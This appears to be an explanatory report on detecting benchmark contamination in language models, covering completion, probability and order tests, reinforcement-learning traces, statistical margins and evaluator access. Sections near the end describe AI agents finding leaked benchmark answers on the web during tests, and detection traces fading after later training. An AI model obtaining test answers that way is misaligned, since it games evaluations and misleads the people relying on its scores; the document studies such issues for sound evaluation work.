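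A search found that eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and one HMMT 2025 problem, had similar versions already online. The first AIME problem asks for which number bases *b* the number written 17 divides the number written 97, that is, when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked that on Quora. Balunovic and colleagues report that most of these problems were easier and that they did not affect the overall results. Still, near copies can raise a model's score on the new test, making the gap between its scores on the old and new tests smaller than the true inflation.

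This difficulty would remain even without exact copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses the term "distributional" for cases where the questions are new but follow patterns so common in the training data that a model can skip the intended reasoning.

A later study looked for inflation in AIME 2025 itself, once models released after the exam could have trained on it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test that came out before all of the models:

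logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γN + ε

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Using it keeps the predictions between 0% and 100%. N is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for earlier ones, α and β are fitted constants, and ε is the error. If the later models had benefited from seeing the exam, γ should be positive. For 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, it was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). This is no clear sign of inflation, but it does not rule out a modest amount.

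Such comparisons are becoming less useful for the best models because they already score so high on new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, describes the easier competitions as saturated and reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. A model at that level could score at most two points higher on an equally hard exam it had already seen.

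### Dates that separate more than exposure

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff takes less work than writing a matching test, but the two groups of questions often differ in other ways. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, most models did equally well or better on items whose sources appeared after their cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.5% of these right and 59.6% of the older ones. The paper concludes that contamination in pretraining is unlikely to have raised the scores. But the model could not have trained on sources that did not yet exist, so its higher score on the newer items probably means they were easier, and that difference could hide some inflation on the older ones. For GPT-5.4, only three items were new enough to count.

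*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, reduces this problem by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on later ones, compared with 38.6 and 31.7 on medium tasks and 18.2 and 22.5 on hard tasks. Older tasks had no consistent advantage, but 40 tasks divided into six groups were too few to reveal a small one.

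In forecasting, a model can score higher on older questions even if it has never seen them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events decided before their training cutoff than on later ones. A model may have learned the earlier outcomes from ordinary news reports, so the gap measures knowledge of the events rather than exposure to the test.

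The opposite pattern, lower scores on newer problems, also has several possible causes. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did significantly worse on more recent problems from an online mathematics forum, and suggests that exposure in pretraining may explain the better results on older ones. The newer problems could also be harder, and correcting for difficulty would require results from humans or from models that had not been exposed to the problems.

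### How large a gap could be chance

Suppose that a model gets 80% of 200 old questions right and 70% of 200 new ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the estimated inflation is 10 points. The standard error, which is the typical error due to chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the inflation could be anything from trivial to very large.

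The interval covers only the chance variation in which questions ended up in each set. If models known to be unexposed score 4 points lower on the new questions, the estimate falls to 6 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 14.4. Uncertainty in the correction would widen it further. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 points higher for periods before its cutoff, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper warns that these figures do not put a limit on the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

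Rewording the old questions can give a more precise answer than writing new ones, because each original is compared with its own rewording. Suppose the model solves 160 of the 200 originals and 140 of the rewordings, with 28 questions solved only in the original form and 8 only in the reworded form. The gap is again 10 points, but the margin of error shrinks from 8.4 points to about 5.7. However, rewording does not detect a model that remembers the solutions.

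Chance affects scores much more on small tests. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the difference between scores of 80% and 70% on two years' tests would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Balunovic and colleagues let each model try every problem four times and count all 120 answers separately when they calculate the interval for a score. Counting answers this way here would reduce the margin to about 11 points. That is too small for predicting performance on other problems, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again.

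For the 89 coding tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the same formula gives margins of about 13 points for DeepSeek's model and 12 for Kimi's, roughly as large as the drops. The true margins are probably smaller, because each changed task is paired with an original and the models attempted each task more than once.

Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,600 questions in each set, and AIME would take more than 50 years to produce that many. GSM1k came close to that size, with 1,205 problems to compare with GSM8K's 1,319. Scores of 80% and 70% on those two sets would give a margin of 3.4 points, so the largest drops on GSM1k were far too big to be due to chance.

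## Can a model's outputs show that it saw a test, and at what stage?

Researchers can look for traces of the original test questions in the text a model writes or in the probabilities it gives to text. An alternative is to test the model on new questions, but these are hard to write, and a model may do worse on them simply because they are harder.

| Method | What the tester needs from the model | Sign of exposure |
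|---|---|---|
| Completion | Its written output | It finishes a truncated question in the original words |
| Probability | The probabilities it gives to a supplied text | It predicts the test's text unusually well |
| Order | The same probabilities, for long runs of questions | It finds the published order more probable than a shuffled one |

None of these methods needs the training data. But many companies provide token probabilities only in part or not at all, which rules out the second and third methods for their models.

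### Finishing a truncated question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each question in MATH-500 and other mathematics tests. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as in the original, with "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?", and then answered it correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

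The table shows how often, in percent, each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

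Exposure to the older tests is by far the best explanation for Qwen's ability to complete their questions. If the endings of MATH-500 questions were easy to guess, Llama should have completed many of them too. Qwen should also have completed some questions from the last two tests, which are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, if it were just good at predicting mathematical text.

A few correct completions would be much weaker evidence that a model saw the test. When Wu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, presumably because competition problems often end in stock phrases. Testers therefore need new questions for comparison here too.

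Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models' continuations contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given 60% of each question, and 72.2% when given the whole question. They contrast this with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on the truncated questions, but that model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly, so it could hardly have done well on truncated ones. The post-trained version of Llama is a fairer comparison, with 43.6% correct on the complete questions and 15.0% on the truncated ones. A right answer to a truncated question is therefore weaker evidence that a model saw the test than a word-for-word completion is.

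The result also depends on how the tester enters the question. Using Qwen's chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the truncated questions from 53.6% to 20.2%, and on complete questions from 72.2% to 50.6%. A tester who can reach a model only through a chat window may therefore find much less evidence of memorization.

These results change how to interpret the large gain that Zuo and colleagues got by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 questions without answers, because the model may have remembered some of the answers from pretraining.

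### Unusually probable text

A model can be familiar with a text without being able to recite it. The simplest measure of familiarity is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when the model predicts the text well. A variant called Min-K% uses only the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, because unfamiliar texts, unlike memorised ones, usually contain a few words the model predicts poorly. A third method, Recall, puts unrelated, unseen text before the question and measures how much the probabilities change.

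All such measures are limited because a model can assign high probability to a plainly worded question of a common type whether or not it has seen that question. Schaeffer and colleagues could detect even a single copy of MATH in a model's training data, but they had trained similar models without it and knew what results to expect from them. An outsider would need, for comparison, either questions from the same source that the model had not seen or a similar model that had not seen the test.

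### A preference for the published order

The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file might, because it may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

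The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. The test also assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when someone made the file. If both are true, the published order is just one more shuffle, and its probability should be as likely to rank first among the shuffles as last. The tester joins the questions into one long text, records the probability the model gives it, does the same for *m* random shuffles, and calculates

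*p* = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1)

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of a benchmark's questions than to any of 99 shuffled orders, *p* is 0.01. A model that had not seen the file would produce this result only 1% of the time.

A very small *p* would require an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into blocks, typically 50, and shuffle the questions within each one. For each block, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders. They then use a *t*-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is greater than zero. If the published order is slightly more probable in most blocks, the combined evidence can be very strong.

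To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even one copy can raise a small model's score.

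Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of exposure. The clearest sign was a *p*-value of 0.001 for Mistral on the easier part of ARC, the school science test. They report 31 *p*-values, and the chance that at least one would be that low by luck is about 3%, so they rightly treat this result with caution.

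*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same test to models with 7 billion weights and flagged all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma. The flagged models may have been exposed to the benchmarks, or the questions may not have been exchangeable. If a file lists several questions about the same passage together, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it never saw the file. Oren and colleagues had this problem with MMLU and excluded 14 of its 57 subject files because the test flagged either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on medical papers.

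The order test works best when a model was trained on a whole benchmark file in its original order, as might happen if a crawl collected the file from GitHub. It cannot detect reworded questions or single questions quoted on separate web pages. It is also poorly suited to detecting exposure during post-training, because developers normally shuffle fine-tuning examples and train on each one separately.

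### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, which gave researchers another reason to suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in rewards assigned by programs, reports a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had.

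Wu and colleagues argue that training with random rewards brought out memorised answers. Their explanation depends on clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If a token starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so over many random updates the token tends to become more probable. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and has no such tendency. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which for a memorised question is the right answer.

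To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, each a random expression with a set number of steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's results on problems with five and ten steps. Random rewards did not reliably improve them, and rewarding wrong answers made them collapse. They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

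The experiment does not rule out mathematical strength as an explanation. A model can be confident of an answer because it has memorised it or because it can reliably solve that kind of problem, and by the researchers' account clipping would increase its confidence in either case. The arithmetic problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. Their answers had long decimals, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. A better comparison would have used new MATH-style problems that Qwen could already solve about as often as those in MATH-500.

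Another explanation is that the model only learned to handle the test's format. Leaving out the chat template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.6 points, about as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template, though they think memory also played a role.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of contamination more directly. They found similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model, and conclude that contamination alone cannot explain them. They calculate that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but gives it no useful learning signal. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and who found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

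Wu and colleagues saw little or no benefit from random rewards for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Chen and colleagues got different results, possibly because they also tested distilled models, which learn from the output of stronger ones. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. A gain under random rewards is therefore poor evidence that a model has seen a test. The case that Qwen2.5 saw MATH-500 is based on its word-for-word completions, so it does not depend on this dispute.

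### A colour code nobody had supplied

A model can also show that it is familiar with a benchmark by using a convention that the prompt did not mention. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and the files store each colour as a digit. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmarks, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, both of which match ARC's colour code.

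Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even a model that knew the ten colours but not their digits would match two colours to the correct digits only once in 90 tries on average. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data were "well represented" in the model, and said it believed models were overfitting to the first two versions of the benchmark "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

The colour code is public, so knowing it does not show that the model had seen the tasks used for scoring. ARC Prize keeps those tasks unpublished, although it has sent some of them to companies' models during testing. The model could have learned the code from the 400 public training tasks or from the many things people have written about them. Its knowledge of the code therefore looks like a result of incidental exposure or task training, and nothing in the evidence points to test-item training.

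In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues repeated that they could not determine whether the exposure was accidental, and added that they could not measure how much it helped. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one way deliberate training could have such an effect. A developer could have a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them and train on the checked solutions, perhaps millions of them. If those puzzles used ARC's colours, the model would know the colour code without having seen any scored tasks. The foundation still describes the exposure as either incidental or intentional.

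### Traces of reinforcement learning

Most probability methods assume that training made the test's text more probable. Reinforcement learning does not train the model on a supplied text, so Tao and colleagues looked for a different trace. They added half of the AIME 2024 problems and half of the AIME 2025 problems to a large set of mathematics problems, then used the set to train two models with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning. They tested whether a detector could tell the AIME problems used in this training from those left out. The 2024 problems might already have been in the models' pretraining data, but the 2025 problems were too recent. They also tested two kinds of newly generated logic puzzle, which could not have been in that data either.

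The Self-Critique detector relies on reinforcement learning's tendency to narrow a model's answers to a few rewarded lines of reasoning. The model first solves a problem, then is shown its own solution and asked to solve the problem another way. If it trained on that problem, it should be more likely to repeat the reasoning that earned the reward.

The detector does not compare the wording of the two answers. It compares how uncertain the model was at each step, using the entropy

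*Hₜ* = −Σᵥ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* that the model could write at position *t*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem about equally likely. The two answers give two sequences of entropies, *E₁* and *E₂*, and the problem's score is

score = cos(*E₁*, *E₂*) × (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer)

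The cosine is high when the uncertain moments fall in the same places, which suggests that the model saw the problem in training. The detector needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position, and on AIME 2025 it did almost as well with the top three as with the top 50.

Tao and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen problem above a randomly chosen unseen one, which would be 50% for guessing. They applied the older methods to the models' answers because reinforcement learning changes the answers more than it changes the probability of the question. The table also includes Min-K%++, which refines Min-K%, and CDD, which measures how similar several answers to the same question are.

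| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-Math-7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51 | 56 | 53 | 41 |
| Min-K% | 49 | 44 | 47 | 40 |
| Min-K%++ | 58 | 45 | 53 | 56 |
| Recall | 61 | 65 | 46 | 56 |
| CDD | 57 | 52 | 49 | 51 |
| Self-Critique | 72 | 72 | 67 | 61 |

Across all four tests, including the logic puzzles, Self-Critique averaged 70% for Qwen and 64% for DeepSeek. The best older method averaged 59% and 54%.

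This is progress, but each AIME figure compares only 15 seen problems with 15 unseen ones. By the usual formula, an AUROC of 72% on so few problems has a standard error of about nine points. The detector's consistent lead over the older methods is more convincing than any single figure. Even with a true AUROC of 72%, it would misrank more than a quarter of the pairs of one seen and one unseen problem, so it could not show that a model had seen a particular question. An outsider would also need comparable unseen problems to know which scores are high.

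Tao and colleagues also tried to distinguish exposure during reinforcement learning from earlier exposure. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on half of the GSM8K test, which many models are thought to have seen in pretraining. Self-Critique worked much better on the problems with weaker signs of earlier exposure than on GSM8K as a whole. It did no better on a random subset of the same size, so the smaller number of problems does not explain the improvement. Exposure in pretraining can apparently make later training harder to detect. But to find the suitable problems, the researchers had to rely on probability measures, which are themselves uncertain evidence of what a model saw.

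### Traces that fade before the score does

The usual order of post-training stages can also weaken the evidence. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on half the questions from six benchmarks, using solutions written by a stronger model, and tried ten detectors. At first, several methods based on probabilities averaged an AUROC of about 73% for a Qwen model, and a method that assumed access to data like the training data reached 89%.

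After a further stage of reinforcement learning, most detectors performed closer to chance, even when that stage contained none of the test questions. The model had not simply forgotten the test, because much of the score inflation remained. The Qwen model fine-tuned with the test questions had scored 8.8 points higher than one fine-tuned without them, and it was still 5 points ahead after both went through reinforcement learning on other questions.

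Wang and colleagues warn that developers could hide cheating by using reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. But this order of training is common, so a developer that had included test questions by mistake could also weaken the evidence without trying to. A faint trace therefore doesn't show whether the developer was hiding cheating or had made an innocent mistake.

Some detectors also fail because they assume that an exposed model will be more confident about questions it has seen than about similar unseen ones. In other experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on test questions raised the models' confidence on unseen questions of the same kind too, and most detectors did little better than chance.

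If a detector finds no sign that a model has seen a test, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the same detector has worked on a similar model that was trained in a similar way and is known to have been exposed, but outsiders seldom know enough about a commercial model's training to make that comparison.

A positive result from a detector does not show that the score is inflated either. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a short period of reinforcement learning raised scores no more when it included the test questions than when it left them out. A detector that correctly identified those questions would have found exposure that had no measurable effect on the scores.

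### When the exposure happened

The clearest evidence of when a model saw a test comes from comparing the model before and after post-training, which is possible when its developer publishes both versions. Wu and colleagues tested both versions of three Qwen3 models. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 questions that each version completed word for word when given the first 60% of the question.

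| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 7.4 |

The earlier versions could only have learned the questions before post-training. The finished versions could easily have been mistaken for models with little exposure to the questions, even though Qwen3-14B answered 74.0% of the complete questions correctly both before and after post-training. Its developer may have trained it on the questions again during post-training, but the completions show no sign of that.

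A test's publication date can also help narrow down when a model saw it. If the test appeared after the model's pretraining data ended, any exposure must have happened after pretraining, which is why AIME 2025 was useful to Tao and colleagues. This method requires an accurate cutoff date, and it can't distinguish exposure during supervised fine-tuning from exposure during reinforcement learning.

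For most commercial models, outsiders can examine only the finished version, and the test was public long before training ended. The models that recited SWE-bench fixes to OpenAI were finished versions, so they could have seen the fixes at any stage of training. Even a firm date for the exposure, such as the one for Qwen3, would not show whether the questions came from a broad crawl or from a collection that someone had chosen, as with Soofi S.

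## How far can an outside observer tell exposure from deliberate training?

Soofi S's training on test questions became known because its developers had disclosed their data. For most commercial models, outsiders have only scores and outputs. These can be good evidence that a model saw a test, but they are much weaker evidence of how the questions got into its training data, and they cannot show whether anyone put the questions there on purpose.

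### Five observations and their rival causes

The table shows roughly how likely five observations are under each explanation of a high score. "Web exposure" means incidental exposure to the test items themselves, while skills learned from similar examples on the web count as general ability.

| Observation | General ability | Task training | Web exposure | Test-item training | What else could cause it |
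|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on items that are common on the web | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Common items may be easier |
| Large drop on new items | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | New items may be harder, or the model looked up answers to the old ones |
| Equal gains on famous and obscure items | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | A crawl collected the complete test file |
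| Word-for-word recall of items | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible | Stock phrases, hints in the prompt, or an item copied from a well-known source |
| Sudden gain between the base and post-trained versions | Likely | Likely | Possible | Likely | A change in answer format, or chance differences between training runs |

Better performance on questions that appear more often on the web is the best of these signs for distinguishing web exposure from training on test items, because a developer who copies a complete test has no reason to favour popular questions. People may copy easy questions onto the web more often, which would produce the same pattern, but difficulty would not explain why the pattern disappeared for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems published after its training data ended.

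Gains on obscure questions provide a similar check. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 15 points both on questions that appear on hundreds of web pages and on questions that appear only in the benchmark's own file. Scattered web pages would have helped more with the widely copied questions, so they don't explain the equal gains well. The other three explanations fit, but so does incidental exposure through a crawl that picked up the whole file from GitHub. The check also fails if the older model already answered nearly all the widely copied questions correctly, because the new model then had little room to improve on them.

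A sudden gain after post-training is the weakest evidence of the five, because a large set of ordinary examples can raise scores more than training on the test items does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on three datasets and tested each version on six benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples, 53.3% after training on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of all six tests, and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test items.

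Scores on individual benchmarks were more informative. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the model trained on the tests scored 44.5%, while the one trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples scored 37.5%. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the model trained on the tests scored lower, with 40.0% against 62.5%. An unexpected lead on one or two tests may therefore be a better reason to investigate than a high average, though a developer who had practised for those tests could produce the same pattern.

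Chance in training can also cause a large jump. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times on the same Greek reasoning data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of 1,000 questions. The usual margin of error for a test of that size, about 3.4 points, accounts for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. The worst version also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so format probably explains part of its low score. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, but they show that a gain of seven or eight points may have no cause in the training data.

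### An example with invented numbers

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine several observations. The observer starts with a prior probability for each explanation and multiplies it by the likelihood of each observation, which is the chance of seeing that observation if the explanation were true. Dividing each of the four products by their sum gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

Suppose a model does well on a public test but much worse on new items, and its accuracy on the public items shows no link to how often they appear on the web. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

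| | General ability | Task training | Web exposure | Test-item training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood of a large drop on new items | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood of no link with web frequency | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| Resulting probability | 13% | 20% | 20% | 47% |

Based on the drop alone, web exposure would be the most likely explanation, at 48%, followed by test-item training at 32%. But the lack of a link with web frequency is strong evidence against web exposure, which makes test-item training the more likely of the two.

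This result depends strongly on the prior. An observer who thinks that developers very rarely train on test items might give that explanation a prior of 2% instead of 10% and scale up the other three priors in proportion. With the same observations, the probability of test-item training is then 14%, with task training and web exposure at 32% each and general ability at 22%. Nobody knows the right prior, because most developers keep their data secret and the best-documented cases come from the few that don't.

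Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent once we know which explanation is true, which may be wrong. If a crawl collected many copies of the complete test file, the model would have seen all the questions about equally often. This would cause a large drop on new items and hide any link with popularity. Among models with web exposure and a large drop, the chance of finding no link might therefore be 0.5 rather than 0.2. The probability of test-item training would then fall from 47% to 36%, slightly below web exposure at 38%. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although several can be true of one model.

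The 47% includes cases where the developer trained on test items by mistake, so the probability that the developer cheated is lower. If an observer believes that half of all test-item training is deliberate, that probability is about 23%. Further tests of the model cannot change how the observer divides the 47% between deliberate and mistaken training, because the same data have the same effect on the model whatever the developer knew.

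### Answers looked up during the test

The example leaves out a cause that has nothing to do with training. A model that can search the web may find the answers to a public test while taking it. It would then do better on old items than on new ones, and might repeat a published solution word for word. If an observer gives this possibility a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected two of its models' results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions that require web research, after improving its method for detecting cheating. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the new method found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way when working alone. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

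When several copies of the model worked together, the method flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right. Finding a leaked answer, like having seen it in training, raises a score only when the model would otherwise have failed. Marking flagged answers wrong without a second attempt may therefore lower a score too much.

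These corrections were all smaller than one percentage point. But they include only cases that Anthropic's earlier method had missed, so they do not measure how often the models found leaked answers in total.

Lookups can be much more common on older tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that search the web to answer questions from six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the main agent opened pages containing the answer for about a quarter of the questions. On most of the benchmarks, it got at least 95% of questions right when it had opened such a page. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, MedQA.

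The researchers report that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on those for which its searches turned up no benchmark-related pages, 20.8%. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three questions, which could add at most two points. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the same comparison would suggest that leaks had lowered the score, since the agent got 90.2% of the questions without such pages right and 87.3% overall.

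Lookups are easier to investigate than training because an evaluator can see which pages an agent opened in the log of its searches. If a test doesn't require web research, the evaluator can turn off the web connection and see whether the gap between old and new items remains. If it does, the evaluator has to block known leaks and check the logs. Anthropic did both for Humanity's Last Exam, using another Claude model to review the logs and staff to check the cases it flagged.

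### What more access would add

Searching the training data is the most direct way to check whether it contains a test, though the result depends on the search method. For open data, this is now practical. Yoneda and colleagues compressed their index of a 1.4-trillion-token web collection to 21.6 terabytes. At the same rate, an index of 15 trillion tokens would take about 236 terabytes, which is not much for a company that trains large models. A developer could build such an index and let evaluators search it without publishing the text, so the main obstacle is probably permission rather than technology.

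Checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage, can show when the exposure happened, as the two versions of Qwen3 did. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR did not list a base model or training data among the things OpenAI provided, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report.

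Data-selection records are more useful than the finished dataset for establishing how and why test items got into the training data. These records include the code used to select datasets, notes on the reasons for selecting them, and staff messages. For Soofi S, searching the finished dataset could at best have found the test items, not the misleading label that led to their inclusion.

#### Marker strings

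Some test files, such as BIG-bench's, contain marker strings, often called canaries. A model that can produce one almost certainly saw it in training, because the strings are too long and random to guess. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's published results because the model had memorised the benchmark's canary.

A model can reproduce a benchmark's marker without having seen the questions, because people also quote markers in articles and discussions. Failure to reproduce the marker is also weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them, since anyone who copies only the questions and answers leaves the marker out. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that markers do not work against a developer who wants to train on the test. If anything, a reproduced marker is slightly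 better evidence of web exposure than of fine-tuning on test items, because a crawl may store the whole file, including the marker, while a fine-tuning dataset usually consists of separate questions and answers.

#### Developers' own reports

Developers can search training data that outsiders can't see, and some publish what they find. Sainz and colleagues included such reports in their public database alongside outsiders' findings. By June 2024 it listed 24 contaminated test sets for GPT-3 and one for Claude 3 Opus. We can't infer from these counts which model saw more tests, because they also depend on who looked and who published the results. OpenAI, for example, had released a detailed analysis of GPT-3's data.

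Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 but warns that contamination may have inflated it. The model's web data extended to May 2025, some months after the competition. The card does not estimate the inflation, and calls the removal of test material from training data "not an exact science".

The card also states that Opus 4.6 was trained on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but not specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Readers have to take the company's word for this. If it is accurate, Claude's training on the public tasks was deliberate, and it was ordinary task training. ARC Prize could not tell from the colour code in Gemini's reasoning whether that model's exposure was deliberate.

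### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could check such statements if developers let them examine the training process. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to provide this access, but it is unclear whether either arrangement lets evaluators search the training data for benchmark questions.

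Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks the more promising of the two. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that training information is too commercially sensitive to publish and that the company is instead giving evaluators deep access to its information. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the METR team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Those tools may well include ways to inspect training data, but in the announcement Anthropic does not promise a search for test items.

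METR's first major report under this access was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One of METR's two possible explanations was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR could not settle that question after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and it would also have needed to know how the competitors train their models.

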